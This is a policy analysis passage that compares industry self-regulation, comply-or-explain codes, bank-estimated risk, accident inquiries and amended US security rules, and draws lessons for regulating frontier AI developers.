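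*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) followed 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. The programme had 130 member firms in 1990 and 160 by 1996, and they owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox took emissions data from the federal Toxics Release Inventory, to which plants must report each year, and weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they are, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's weighted emissions with those expected from a plant of its size in the same line of business.

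Members polluted more than comparable non-members at the start, and they didn't catch up. From 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points compared with the late 1980s, while members' rose by about 2. When King and Lenox measured each firm against its own sector, members again improved more slowly, by about a ninth of the typical spread between firms.

That last result is less certain, because the gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time. This method controls for lasting differences between firms, but it relies only on firms that joined or left the programme during the period, and few did. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about saying that the programme slowed its members down, but more confident that it didn't speed them up.

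The main weakness is that companies chose whether to join. Members might have looked dirtier in 1990 because they reported their emissions more carefully, or they might already have made the easy cuts. The statistical models also explain less than 7% of the variation in improvement between firms. The study measures routine emissions, although an accident had ruined the industry's reputation. King and Lenox chose emissions because accidents are too rare to be informative.

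King and Lenox suggest that a company might join and then do little because a shared code can protect it in two ways, and dirtier companies have the most to gain from both. Outsiders find it harder to pick out careless companies when every member can point to the same code. After an accident, a company could also use its membership to argue that it had followed accepted practice and hadn't been negligent.

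King and Lenox contrast this with the US nuclear industry, where an earlier scholar had judged self-regulation highly successful. After the Three Mile Island accident, nuclear operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. Twice, the institute gave its assessment of a plant to the government regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. The industry also had fewer companies, and they competed less. King and Lenox conclude that a shared code probably needs sanctions from outsiders who know enough to judge the members.

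The study's findings describe the chemical industry's programme in the 1990s, before outsiders began to check it. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry responded that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. King says in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report credited the research with a direct role in these changes.

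### Comply or explain in practice

The Combined Code, the version of Britain's corporate governance code in force from 1998, used the follow-or-explain principle described earlier, which the British call "comply or explain". In *Corporate Governance in the UK*, Faure-Grimaud, Arcot and Bruno (2005) checked the annual reports of 245 large non-financial companies from December 1998 to June 2004 against eight of the code's provisions, including a one-year limit on directors' notice periods and a minimum of one-third non-executives on the board.

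Average compliance with a provision of the code rose from 77% to 91%, and the share of companies following all eight provisions rose from under 10% to 56%. Compliance rose most for the two provisions that were new or much stricter than in the previous code. Compliance with the limit on notice periods rose from 35% to 80%, and the share of companies with a senior independent director rose from 57% to 92%. This suggests that the code itself had some effect, because companies had less reason to make these changes before.

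The explanations were much worse. In 17% of the departures, the company gave no reason, although the code required one. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues sorted the remaining explanations by whether they mentioned any specific, verifiable circumstance. The drugmaker GlaxoSmithKline, for instance, gave its executives two-year notice periods and explained that it needed to protect its intellectual property and compete for managers worldwide. Those reasons were specific enough for a shareholder to dispute. Rentokil Initial, a business services company, said only that longer contracts were in the company's best interests.

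For a typical provision, about 90 out of 100 companies complied. Of the ten that didn't, two gave no reason, six gave a reason that could have applied to almost any company, and two gave a specific one. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues were generous in counting reasons as specific, since they didn't judge whether those reasons made business sense.

Companies also made little use of their freedom to adapt. Most kept the same explanation year after year until they switched to full compliance. Only one company in the sample stopped following a provision and gave a specific reason that wasn't purely temporary.

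The code relied on shareholders to judge the explanations, and they seem to have paid little attention. The supermarket chain Morrisons departed from six of the eight provisions and gave either no reason or a poor one. Shareholders apparently didn't mind until 2004, when the company took over a rival and issued a string of profit warnings. They then pressed for changes, and Morrisons appointed its first non-executive directors the following year.

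Investors who paid attention to companies' explanations might have profited, since shares in companies that complied or gave specific reasons for not complying returned 5% a year more than shares in the rest. But well-run companies may write better reports, so this doesn't prove that good explanations lead to good management.

The study's main weakness is that every company in it was subject to the code. Without a comparison group, it can't show how companies would have behaved under a fixed rule, or whether following the code made them better run. Sorting the explanations also involved some judgement.

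Faure-Grimaud and colleagues think the right amount of freedom depends on the provision. Little would be lost by making a provision compulsory if nearly every company complies and the rest give no good reason for departing from it, as with the minimum share of non-executive directors. Freedom is worth more when companies often have specific reasons to depart, as they did with the provision on the senior independent director.

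Compliance has stayed high. *More scrutiny on the way for 'comply or explain'* (Hinks, 2015) quotes the regulator's chairman as saying that 94% of companies followed all of the code's provisions, or all but one or two, in 2014. The regulator still planned to examine the explanations companies gave for departing from the code. In *From principles to prosperity*, a more recent Institute of Directors article, a former supporter of the system argues that it is no longer useful. On this view, big index funds own shares in thousands of companies and can't discuss each one's reasons, so a company that departs from the code risks criticism however good its reasons are. If so, an optional code can become almost compulsory without anyone deciding that it should.

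### Banks that estimated their own risk

Regulators require a bank to fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, known as capital, so it can absorb losses when borrowers default. Capital is expensive, so banks prefer to hold less of it. Under the standard approach, an unsecured loan to a company normally needs capital equal to 8% of the loan, however safe the borrower is. From 2007, the international agreement Basel II also let banks use their own models to estimate the chance that a borrower would default within a year. A formula turns that estimate into a "risk weight", and the required capital is 8% of the loan multiplied by the risk weight.

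Here is how that works for an unsecured loan of €100 million, using the formula and the typical estimates in Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*:

| | Estimated chance of default | Risk weight | Capital required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard approach | Not used | 100% | €8.0 million |
| Bank's model, higher estimate | 0.54% | 76% | €6.1 million |
| Bank's model, lower estimate | 0.38% | 65% | €5.2 million |

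The bank frees about €900,000 of capital by lowering its estimate from 0.54% to 0.38%, but the loan is no safer. Nobody could tell from a single loan that the lower estimate was wrong, because the borrower will most likely repay whichever estimate is right.

Behn and colleagues studied German loans of at least €1.5 million from 2008 to 2012. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in their sample, mostly the largest, used their own models. Supervisors had to approve each model before a bank could use it to set capital, and they did so gradually, one group of loans at a time. For several years, the same bank therefore had some loans with approved models and others whose models were still awaiting approval. It estimated the chance of default for all of these loans, but its estimates affected capital only for those with approved models.

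On loans where the estimate affected how much capital the banks had to hold, they predicted that 1.8% of borrowers would default within a year, and 2.6% did. On the other loans, they predicted that 2.6% would default, and 2.2% did. The banks underestimated defaults only on the loans where a low estimate saved them money.

To check whether the two groups of borrowers were simply different, Behn and colleagues looked at companies that had borrowed from two banks at once, where only one bank's capital requirement depended on its estimate. Both banks were estimating the chance that the same company would default within the year. The estimates that affected capital requirements were 22% to 29% lower.

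The gap between predicted and actual default rates was also widest for the loans that banks rated safest, where the capital formula is steepest and lowering an estimate saves the most capital. In the safest-rated quarter of loans, the actual default rate was about nine times the predicted one, compared with 1.2 times in the riskiest-rated quarter. Some of this gap would appear even if banks estimated honestly, because the loans a bank rates safest will include some that it rated too safe by mistake. But honest mistakes should also make the riskiest-rated loans default less often than predicted, and they defaulted more often. Banks with less spare capital also gave the same borrower lower risk estimates than other banks did.

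If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed about €35 billion more capital for the unsecured part of these loans, an increase of 76%.

Behn and colleagues found the errors mostly in new loans, and they don't accuse the banks of fraud. Banks didn't cut the estimates on existing loans when a model was approved, a change supervisors would probably have noticed. A loan officer who doubts a borrower's management, for example, has less reason to record those doubts if they would raise the bank's costs.

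Competition between banks could also make the estimates too low, even if nobody is trying to save capital. If several banks compete to lend to a company, the one that estimates the lowest risk may offer the best terms and win the business, so the estimates on new loans will tend to be too low. Behn and colleagues can't rule this out, but they argue that banks charged higher interest on the loans whose risk was understated, which suggests that the banks knew about the risk. However, the researchers had to work out the interest rates from companies' accounts and could do so for only about 4% of the loans. The evidence that the estimates were too low is much stronger than the evidence that the banks knew it. Three other research teams have confirmed the main findings in different settings.

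Supervisors didn't notice this because they assessed hundreds of models one at a time, each with few defaults to learn from, and couldn't see the interest rates. The researchers could pool data from all 45 banks. International regulators have since agreed on a state-set baseline that lets banks keep their models but limits how low their estimates and the resulting capital requirements can go.

### Why the results differ

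| Study | Could researchers measure results? | Who checked? | Did a firm gain by being lenient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bennear, planning laws | Yes, from reported toxic releases | State agencies could enforce the duty to plan | It avoided the cost of changes, though some changes saved money |
| King and Lenox, Responsible Care | Yes, from reported toxic releases | Each company assessed itself | Yes, it shared the code's good name without the cost |
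| Faure-Grimaud and colleagues, comply or explain | Compliance, yes; quality of management, hardly | Shareholders, who seldom looked at the reasons | Managers kept more freedom, at some risk of criticism |
| Behn and colleagues, bank models | Yes, from defaults | Supervisors approved each model | Yes, it needed less capital at once |

Under both the planning laws and Responsible Care, firms were supposed to work out their own ways to pollute less, but the results differed. One likely reason is that the state laws were compulsory. A dirty factory couldn't improve its image by following them, because cleaner factories had to follow them too. Joining Responsible Care, however, set a company apart from non-members. Agencies could also punish a factory that didn't plan. But the studies covered different industries and used different methods, so they can't show which of these differences mattered.

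The banks' experience shows that checks alone may not be enough. Bank supervisors had far more power than the chemical industry's trade association, and the results were easy to measure, yet the banks' estimates were still too low for five years. Banks benefited greatly and immediately from low estimates, while the evidence that the estimates were too low built up slowly and was spread across many banks.

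States adopted cybersecurity safe harbours at different times, so researchers could in principle compare data breaches across states as Bennear compared toxic releases. Breaches would be harder to measure, because a company reports a breach only if it notices it, and the recognised frameworks include closer monitoring of company systems. A safe harbour that improved security could therefore lead to more reported breaches, at least at first.

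### What carries over to AI

The methods mostly don't carry over. Behn and colleagues had about 238,000 yearly records of loans under the banks' own models, and about 6,200 of those borrowers defaulted. If there were five frontier developers and a new rule halved each one's yearly chance of a catastrophic accident from 2% to 1%, the chance of seeing no accident in ten years would be about 36% without the rule and 60% with it. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence that the rule worked.

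The incentives carry over better. A developer testing its own model for dangerous capabilities is like a bank estimating its own risk, since a worrying result can be expensive. Without falsifying anything, the developer can choose an easier test, spend less time trying to draw out the dangerous behaviour, or give itself the benefit of the doubt in a borderline case. The temptation should be greatest when a model is close to the threshold. SB 53 makes this problem harder to detect than it was in banking, because developers choose their own thresholds as well as their own tests.

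The bank study's most convincing evidence came from comparing two estimates of the same risk, only one of which affected the bank's costs. For AI, an outside evaluator with full access to a model and nothing to gain from a good result could provide the second estimate. If developers' own results were consistently more reassuring than the evaluator's, a regulator could notice after a few releases, without waiting for an accident.

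Comply or explain is the closest match to the clauses in California, New York and Illinois, but it was stricter in that the UK code listed its provisions. A reader could see exactly what a company had departed from. The state AI laws name no standards, so a developer can write a general statement without revealing that it has departed from anything. However, there are so few frontier developers that poor explanations should be easier to spot than in the UK, if someone has a reason to look and can do something about them.

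Frontier AI resembles the nuclear industry in some ways and the chemical industry in others. It has few developers, and an accident at one would damage the reputation of all, which gives each a reason to watch the others. But they compete much harder than nuclear operators did, and most of the US has no regulator with the power to shut down a developer whose practices its peers consider unsafe.

Researchers could study more frequent events in AI, such as attempted thefts of model weights or cases where users get around a model's safeguards. King and Lenox similarly measured emissions instead of accidents. But toxic emissions are harmful in themselves, so reducing them is worthwhile even if it doesn't show that another disaster like Bhopal is less likely. A developer could likewise reduce everyday misuse and still face a catastrophe with different causes.

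## What accident inquiries found

Catastrophes are too rare to study with the methods that worked on emissions and loan defaults, but after a bad one a government may appoint a judge or a panel of experts to spend months investigating the cause. Four such investigations examined the safety rules as well as the accident. After the Piper Alpha oil platform burned in 1988, Lord Cullen's inquiry led Britain to move away from detailed offshore rules and let operators choose their own safety measures. The other three investigations, into New Zealand's leaking homes, the Grenfell Tower fire in London and the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig accident, found that firms had used the freedom the rules gave them badly and that officials had let them do so.

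### Piper Alpha and the safety case

On 6 July 1988, condensate, a light liquid fuel, leaked and exploded on Piper Alpha, a platform that Occidental Petroleum ran in the British North Sea. Lord Cullen's inquiry concluded that the night shift had started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. The fire burst the gas pipelines linking Piper Alpha to neighbouring platforms, and 167 men died.

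At the time, separate regulations covered things such as lifeboats and firefighting equipment, and Department of Energy inspectors checked platforms against them. An operator could satisfy every regulation without working out what would happen if a gas pipeline burst near the crew's quarters. The operator had little choice of equipment, but it ran the platform day to day largely as it liked, including the maintenance permit system that failed that night. An inspector had visited the month before, but Cullen thought the visit was too superficial to test safety well.

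Cullen's inquiry took 13 months and produced 106 recommendations, according to Vielvoye (1990). The main one was to replace prescriptive law with a "goal setting" approach, as *The lifecycle approach to hazard management* describes it. Each operator would write a safety case, the kind of document that Schuett and colleagues want from AI developers. In it, the operator identifies the platform's major hazards, explains how it will control them, and shows that the crew could take shelter and escape. The platform may not operate until the regulator accepts the safety case.

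A hypothetical prescriptive rule might require every operator to build a fire wall that withstands fire for one hour. An operator writing a safety case would instead start by estimating how long a burst pipeline could burn on its own platform. If the estimate was three hours, it would need a stronger wall, or valves to cut off the fuel sooner. A government engineer could then ask why the operator had assumed three hours instead of five.

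The new regulations took effect from 31 May 1993, with a transition period, according to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. HSE had by then taken over offshore safety from the Department of Energy, whose job had also included promoting oil production. Operators could draw on guidance about designing against fires and explosions, which their trade association developed with HSE and the drilling and design contractors.

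Operators were therefore freer to choose their own measures, but they could no longer operate until somebody had accepted those measures. SB 53 lets AI developers choose their measures and operate without waiting for anyone to accept them.

Piper Alpha is weaker evidence against prescriptive rules than people often suggest. The permit system that failed was the company's own, and a more thorough inspector might have noticed its faults under the old rules. Britain also changed the type of rule and the regulator at almost the same time, so nobody can tell which change mattered more. No accident on that scale had happened on a British platform before 1988, so the absence of one since doesn't prove that the reforms worked. Woolfson, a critic of how the government carried out the reforms, argued that the promised "safety culture" developed slowly because officials were keener to reduce burdens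 on business than to enforce the existing rules.

### New Zealand's leaky buildings

In the 1980s, 19 New Zealand government departments helped regulate building under more than 30 acts, and local bylaws differed around the country. The Building Act 1991, which took full effect in January 1993, replaced these rules with a single performance-based code. One clause was meant to protect people from illness or injury caused by water getting in from outside.

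*Report of the Overview Group on the Weathertightness of Buildings*, a 2002 investigation by Hunn, Bond and Kernohan for the building regulator, describes two ways a builder could meet the code. The builder could follow an "acceptable solution", an official design that the local council had to accept, or propose any other design as an "alternative solution", which was allowed if the council was "satisfied on reasonable grounds" that the result would meet the code. An owner could also hire a private certifier to do the technical checking instead of the council.

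Buyers in the 1990s liked a Mediterranean look, with smooth plaster walls, balconies and no eaves. Builders often achieved it with sealed sheets of cladding over a timber frame. Many left out flashings, the strips that carry water away from joints, and used untreated timber. When the joints moved and cracked, water got in and couldn't get out. Hunn and colleagues found that large parts of some frames had rotted within two years of construction.

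Councils and certifiers had approved these buildings. Hunn and colleagues concluded that it had become "too easy" to get approval for an alternative cladding system. Officials often accepted product appraisals from the Building Research Association of New Zealand (BRANZ) without question, and no rule required them to inspect a building during construction. They seldom checked the flashings before the cladding went on, partly because the fees didn't cover more visits. Some councils judged staff by how many approvals they issued and how fast.

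The same officials took more care over whether a building would stand up, for which the regulator had published detailed recipes and criteria for judging other designs. Its documents on moisture were "exceedingly light on detail", so officials had nothing definite to measure a design against. Inspectors put their effort into the parts of the code they could check. This comparison is more informative than most in an inquiry because the law, the builders and the councils were the same in both cases. However, the guidance on structure was better partly because engineers knew more about structure than about sealed cladding.

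The builders' incentives were poor too. A developer could put its company into liquidation once the homes were finished, leaving the owners with nobody to sue for the repairs except perhaps the council. In the menu model, this means the developer's share of the harm was close to zero. Developers left out flashings and a second line of defence against water, although builders told Hunn and colleagues that these would have added little to the cost of a building.

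Large housing companies that sold tried and tested standard designs generally didn't have the leaks, though they had the same freedom to choose as other builders.

The cost of the failure was unclear for years. Hunn and colleagues estimated that New Zealand was building 1,200 to 2,400 apartments a year with this sort of cladding. If half of them needed repairs at NZ$20,000 each, the bill for a decade would be NZ$120 million to NZ$240 million. A 2009 PricewaterhouseCoopers estimate for the government was about NZ$11.3 billion. It covered houses as well as apartments, but it was nearly 50 times the top of the earlier range.

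Even so, Hunn and colleagues called the act "fundamentally sound", and most of the people they interviewed didn't want the old rules back. They recommended more prescriptive official recipes for keeping water out, clearer criteria for when an official should be "satisfied", and guidelines for inspections. They also wanted the regulator to keep sealed cladding out of its recipes for high-risk areas until somebody had shown it worked.

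Scoop's *Building report 'sobering' says Minister* (2002) reports that the minister responsible took comfort in the finding that no building that complied with the code had yet leaked. That finding is nearly true by definition, because under a performance-based code a building that lets in harmful amounts of water doesn't comply. Parliament replaced the act in 2004, but several later studies still found leaks in houses less than ten years old, according to BRANZ's *Weathertightness*.

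### Grenfell Tower and the optional guidance

Grenfell Tower is a concrete block of flats in west London. During a refurbishment that ended in 2016, contractors covered its walls with insulation and aluminium panels. The panels had a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns readily. On 14 June 2017 a fire in one flat spread up the outside of the building, and 72 people died.

English law required a building's external walls to "adequately resist the spread of fire", given its height, use and position. The law didn't specify which materials met this requirement, so the government also published optional guidance, Approved Document B. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry (2024) explained in its final report that a court could treat following the guidance as evidence of compliance and departing from it as evidence of a breach, but neither was proof.

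For tall buildings, the guidance offered two routes. A builder could set fire to a full-size test wall and measure how far the flames spread, or choose each part of the wall by its fire rating. On the second route, the insulation had to be of "limited combustibility", but the outer panel needed only a good rating for its surface. A panel with a metal skin and a plastic core might therefore satisfy the guidance even though the finished wall broke the law. Some lawyers and experts argued that other wording, such as the word "filler" in the paragraph on insulation, covered the core. The inquiry disagreed, and said the guidance should have warned designers explicitly about such panels.

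The Grenfell inquiry found that many people in the industry treated the guidance as if it were the law. It thought this inevitable, since officials had written the guidance like a rulebook and hadn't clearly said otherwise. Many professionals were also uncomfortable with the broad legal requirement, and many lacked the competence to choose materials based on it. The director of the architects' firm and the two men who led its work on the tower had never overclad a residential high-rise, which casts doubt on the assumption behind flexible clauses that a firm knows its own risks best.

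The builders didn't follow the guidance, because neither insulation product met it. Most of the witnesses involved in the design either thought they had chosen the wall part by part or didn't know which route to compliance they had taken.

Better advice was available in a June 2014 note from the Building Control Alliance, which represents the people who check building work. The alliance warned that a good surface rating doesn't mean a material won't burn. But the same note let a builder skip the fire test and instead commission a desk study predicting the result. At first an accredited testing body had to write the study. A year later the alliance allowed any "suitably qualified fire specialist" to do it, without saying what the qualifications were. Nobody used a desk study at Grenfell, but the note shows a difficulty with any duty to consider industry best practices, because a builder who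 fulfilled the duty by reading it would have found both a warning and a way around the test.

Manufacturers had also misled the market. The inquiry found that Celotex, which made most of the insulation, had added fire-resistant boards to the wall it tested and omitted them from its description of the test.

The local council's building control department had to check the plans, and the inquiry called it "the last line of defence". The architects applied in August 2014, after some site work had begun, and sent incomplete drawings nearly two months later. The council's surveyor should have rejected the application, but he was trying to "work with" the applicant. He had worked at the council for more than 25 years, but this was his first high-rise cladding job, and he recalled overseeing 120 to 130 projects at the time. He hadn't read the main industry guidance. He also took comfort from hearing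 that contractors had put the same cladding on many other tall buildings.

This is the circularity problem in practice. The cladding's use on earlier buildings became a reason to approve it for the next one, though nobody had established that it was safe on any of them.

The inquiry recommended a complete overhaul of the guidance. It said officials should draft the guidance conservatively, so that a builder who followed it could be confident of meeting the law, and revise it at least once a year. It also recommended a single construction regulator, and the government was still consulting on that proposal in early 2026.

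England now has a Building Safety Regulator, which must approve work on high-rise homes before it starts. Approval can be slow. The UK government's *Progress report May 2026* (2026) lists as an achievement a 15-week fall in the average wait for new buildings since June 2025. A 15-week delay would matter more to an AI developer than to a builder.

### Deepwater Horizon and the American Petroleum Institute

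On 20 April 2010 oil and gas burst out of the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig that BP had hired from Transocean. Eleven workers died, and oil flowed into the sea for almost three months.

The Minerals Management Service, the federal regulator of offshore drilling, relied heavily on standards from the American Petroleum Institute (API) and had made many of them binding by writing them into its regulations. API also published the relief-valve document in BP's Ohio refinery case.

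The standards still left gaps. Before the rig moved on, the crew had to find out whether the cement at the bottom of the well would hold. They lowered the pressure inside the well and watched to see if it rose again, which would suggest a leak. It rose, but they persuaded themselves that the cause was harmless. A presidential commission found that neither the regulations nor the industry's written procedures required this test or explained how to interpret it. BP and its contractors were therefore free to decide the most important question that night for themselves. Making API's standards legally binding would not have helped, because API had written nothing about the test.

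The commission blamed the gaps partly on who wrote the standards. *API is compromised says Deepwater report*, from the campaign group Oil Change International, quotes the commission's conclusion that API's "ability to serve as a reliable standard-setter for drilling safety is ..." because API is also the industry's main lobbyist. Safety+Health's *Government, industry unprepared for risks* reports that API had for years opposed proposals for stricter regulation. An industry representative told the commission that API's standards had come to express the "lowest common denominator", a level that almost every operator could already reach.

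Lobbying can lower a standard even if every engineer on the committee is honest. Once regulators start copying a trade body's standards into law, a demanding standard costs all the body's members money, including those who would have ignored a voluntary one. Members then have a reason to vote for the loosest text that outsiders will accept. Giving a standard more legal force may therefore weaken its next version, unless people outside the industry also have a say in it.

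Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* reports that the commission recommended an independent safety agency and an industry safety institute like the one that inspects nuclear plants. The commission also wanted standards reviewed at least every five years, which would be far too slow for frontier AI. Scientific American's *Safety First* points out that offshore rigs vary more than nuclear reactors do, so inspectors from one company might have less to teach another. Companies might also need an antitrust exemption to inspect one another, a worry the drafters of SB 1047 shared.

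In 2011 the industry set up a Center for Offshore Safety, but it did so inside API.

### The sites that nobody investigated

*Presidential Commission Fails to Recognize Safety Improvements* (Van Ryan, 2011) reports API's objection that the commission was judging a whole industry by "a single incident". API had an obvious interest in saying so, but the objection has some merit, because investigators don't visit the rigs where crews ran the same test under the same rules and read it correctly.

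If overworked officials approve the cladding on 900 of 1,000 towers and one tower burns, there is a 90% chance that an inquiry will find that an overworked official approved its cladding, even if overwork has no effect on fires. To learn whether it does, investigators would need to know how often fires happen at the other 100 towers, which they can't learn from one fire.

Hindsight adds to the problem, because after a disaster the warnings about the decisions that mattered look clearer than they did at the time. An inquiry's recommendations are also predictions. Cullen had good reasons to expect safety cases to work offshore, but the Piper Alpha disaster provided no test of them because the platform didn't have one.

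Inquiries are much better at showing how a failure happened. The Grenfell inquiry established what the surveyor had read, whom he trusted and why he didn't reject the plans, even though the council had lost its paper file on the project. A statistical study of fires would not have shown this. In the New Zealand investigation, leaks were common enough that Hunn and colleagues could also compare buildings that leaked with buildings that didn't.

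### Who had to accept the firm's choice

| Case | Rule in force | Who checked in advance | What went wrong with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piper Alpha | Detailed rules on equipment | Nobody had to accept an overall plan for major accidents | Inspectors looked at items, and superficially |
| Leaky buildings | Broad code with optional recipes | Council or private certifier | No clear criteria for moisture; too much trust in product appraisals |
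| Grenfell Tower | Broad requirement with optional guidance | Council's building control | An overstretched surveyor without the right knowledge |
| Deepwater Horizon | Regulations that drew on API standards | Minerals Management Service, which approved BP's well plans | Too little expertise, and no standard for the crucial test |

In every case except Piper Alpha, an official had approved the work before the harm occurred. Requiring approval is therefore not enough unless the official understands the choice, has criteria for judging it, and is willing to refuse. The offshore safety case regime was meant to meet all three conditions, which is a large part of why it differs from simple deregulation.

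A checker's willingness to refuse may matter as much as competence. The Department of Energy wanted oil production, and the Minerals Management Service collected the government's revenue from it. Some New Zealand councils wanted to attract developers, and private certifiers depended on the owners who hired them. The Kensington surveyor saw his job partly as helping the applicant. The checkers who lacked expertise also had reasons to be lenient, so these four cases can't show which problem did more damage.

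The state laws on frontier AI don't require anyone to accept a developer's safety measures before it releases a model. The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers would judge the largest developers' measures, but as private bodies they could end up closer to New Zealand's building certifiers than to HSE. That would depend largely on the criteria they had to apply. They could test a model's security with hired attackers, much as a beam can be checked against published criteria. Judging a developer's work on dangerous capabilities would be more like having to be "satisfied on reasonable grounds" that a wall would keep out the rain.

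## What happened when regulators rewrote their rules

Britain rewrote its offshore rules after a disaster and a public inquiry. Without such an inquiry, four US regulators have changed, or proposed to change, how much choice they give firms, some reducing it and others expanding it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) added named security measures to a flexible rule for financial firms, and health officials have proposed much the same for medical records. Pipeline regulators wrote a prescriptive rule and loosened it a year later. The aviation regulator replaced detailed design rules for small aircraft with broad goals and a list of accepted ways to meet them.

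An agency that amends a regulation normally has to publish its reasons and answer objections, so the record shows what officials thought had gone wrong. The record is much weaker evidence that the new rule works better, because the people who wrote it had already decided to change the old one.

### Financial data: two named measures

The FTC's Safeguards Rule took effect in May 2003. It covers financial firms that the banking agencies don't supervise, such as mortgage lenders, debt collectors, tax preparers and car dealers that lease out vehicles. The original rule was management-based, meaning that each firm had to identify foreseeable risks to its customers' information, design safeguards against them, and test and adjust those safeguards. The safeguards had to suit the firm's size, its activities and the sensitivity of its data, but the rule didn't specify what they should be.

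In October 2021 the FTC's commissioners voted 3–2 to add much more detail to the rule, according to Ellman of the Consumer Data Industry Association. The FTC's *Standards for Safeguarding Customer Information* (2021) contains the new text and the agency's reasons.

| Subject | From 2003 | After the 2021 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Person in charge | One or more employees | A single "Qualified Individual", who may work for a contractor |
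| Risk assessment | Required, in any form | Written, with criteria for judging risks and existing safeguards |
| Encryption | Not named | All customer information, both in storage and on outside networks |
| Logging in | Not named | Multi-factor authentication for anyone using an information system |
| Testing | Regular | Continuous monitoring, or a simulated attack every year and a scan for known weaknesses every six months |
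| Report to the board | Not required | In writing, at least once a year |

Encrypted data is unreadable without a key. Multi-factor authentication requires users to prove who they are in at least two ways, such as with a password and a fingerprint. Firms with information on fewer than 5,000 consumers still have to encrypt data, but they don't have to write a risk assessment, run the simulated attacks or report to the board.

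A firm can still use substitutes for both named measures. If encryption is infeasible, it may use other effective controls that its Qualified Individual has approved. The same person may replace multi-factor authentication with equivalent or better controls, but has to approve them in writing. This is stricter than follow or explain, because a firm with a good explanation still needs an adequate substitute. The FTC thought that if nobody had to make a formal decision, firms would be much more likely to leave data unencrypted without any substitute.

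An AI law could treat model weights the same way, for instance by requiring developers to encrypt stored weights unless their head of security approves an equally secure alternative in writing. Developers could still choose a different measure, but the legislature would set the default.

Trade groups objected that official guidelines for banks require encryption of stored data only if a bank's own risk assessment calls for it. The FTC replied that examiners regularly visit banks and check their security, whereas it "does not have the ability to examine each financial institution" under its rule. The firms it regulates therefore need a rule they can apply without talking to a regulator. By this reasoning, flexible wording suits an industry that officials inspect closely, and officials do not inspect frontier AI closely in California.

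The FTC also considered a safe harbour for firms that followed an outside standard, such as NIST's cybersecurity framework. Cisco, the network equipment maker, wanted the rule tied to NIST's guidance so that the two would evolve together. Consumer Reports opposed a safe harbour because firms have to respond to new threats regardless of what a framework requires. The FTC rejected the idea, mainly because its staff would have had to keep checking that each standard was still good enough and establish in every investigation whether the firm had followed it.

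The agency was wary even of giving examples. Several commenters asked it to list text messages as an acceptable second factor for logging in. It declined because firms might treat the example as a safe harbour and stop considering the risks of text messages, which are cheap and convenient but less secure than some alternatives.

The new rule does contain one small flexible clause. It requires encryption to be "consistent with current cryptographic standards" but does not name those standards. The FTC added the phrase after realising that, under its first draft, a firm could have scrambled its data in some easily reversible way and called that encryption.

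### The dissenters' case

The two commissioners who voted no made the case for flexibility in *Joint Statement of Commissioners Noah Joshua Phillips and Christine S. Wilson* (Phillips and Wilson, 2021). They argued that five years of review had produced many opinions but no data showing that the old rule had failed. Some of the breaches cited in support of the change had happened at companies the rule didn't cover. The new text drew heavily on rules that New York's financial regulator had adopted in 2016, and nobody had yet measured what those rules had achieved.

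They also thought the change might make security worse. The amended rule requires a firm to assess its risks and then take certain precautions whatever the assessment finds. A bank lobby group had reported that security teams were spending about 40% of their time on compliance. At one firm, reconciling its programme with a new official framework had delayed an attack-detection tool by three to six months. These figures come from an industry that wanted fewer rules, but they describe a real burden that regulators seldom count.

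Phillips and Wilson doubted that firms would use the exceptions. A security chief who approves an alternative to encryption takes the blame if thieves steal the data, while one who encrypts everything is safe from criticism. A default with exceptions could therefore work much like a fixed requirement. Cisco raised the opposite worry, that attackers would eventually learn to beat multi-factor authentication and a firm that still used it would be fully compliant but badly protected.

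Much of the argument was about Equifax, the credit reporting company that hackers broke into in 2017. In a joint statement, FTC Chair Lina Khan and Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter said that Equifax had allegedly left the data of 145 million consumers unencrypted, and that its scanner had missed the vulnerability for four months because nobody had set it to cover the whole network. The new rule would have required Equifax to encrypt the data and keep an inventory of its systems. But Consumer Reports, which generally supported the amendments, wasn't sure they would have prevented the breach.

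The old rule already covered Equifax, and the FTC used it against the company in 2019. As with Wyndham, flexible wording didn't stop the agency from acting after a breach. A company that neglected a general duty to protect its data might also have neglected a specific one, though a specific duty is harder to misunderstand.

Neither the FTC nor its critics had good figures on cost. The Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy complained that the FTC hadn't gathered enough data on costs or benefits for small firms. Two commenters sent summaries of their expected expenses, but the FTC found them too short on detail to evaluate. The FTC argued that cheap or free tools existed for most of the new duties, and that firms complying with the old rule would already be doing most of what the new one required.

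The FTC gave firms until December 2022 to comply with the main additions, then extended the deadline to June 2023. In November 2023, a further amendment, also called *Standards for Safeguarding Customer Information* (2023), required firms to report larger breaches to the agency. That requirement took effect in May 2024, almost a year after firms had to start encrypting. The FTC will be able to count breaches reported under the new requirement, but it has no comparable count from before it.

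### Health data: required and addressable measures

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) started with a more structured rule than the FTC's. The HHS Security Rule, published in 2003 under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), protects electronic health information at hospitals, doctors' practices, insurers and their contractors. Congress had told HHS to adopt standards from an accredited private body where any existed, but no such body had written one for health data security, so HHS wrote its own.

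The rule sets broad standards and lists specific measures under many of them. HHS made 13 measures "required" because it thought nobody could protect health data without them. The others, including encryption, are "addressable". A clinic must first decide whether encrypting its records is reasonable and appropriate in its circumstances. If it is, the clinic must encrypt them. If it isn't, the clinic must write down why. It must also adopt an equivalent alternative, unless that isn't reasonable and appropriate either.

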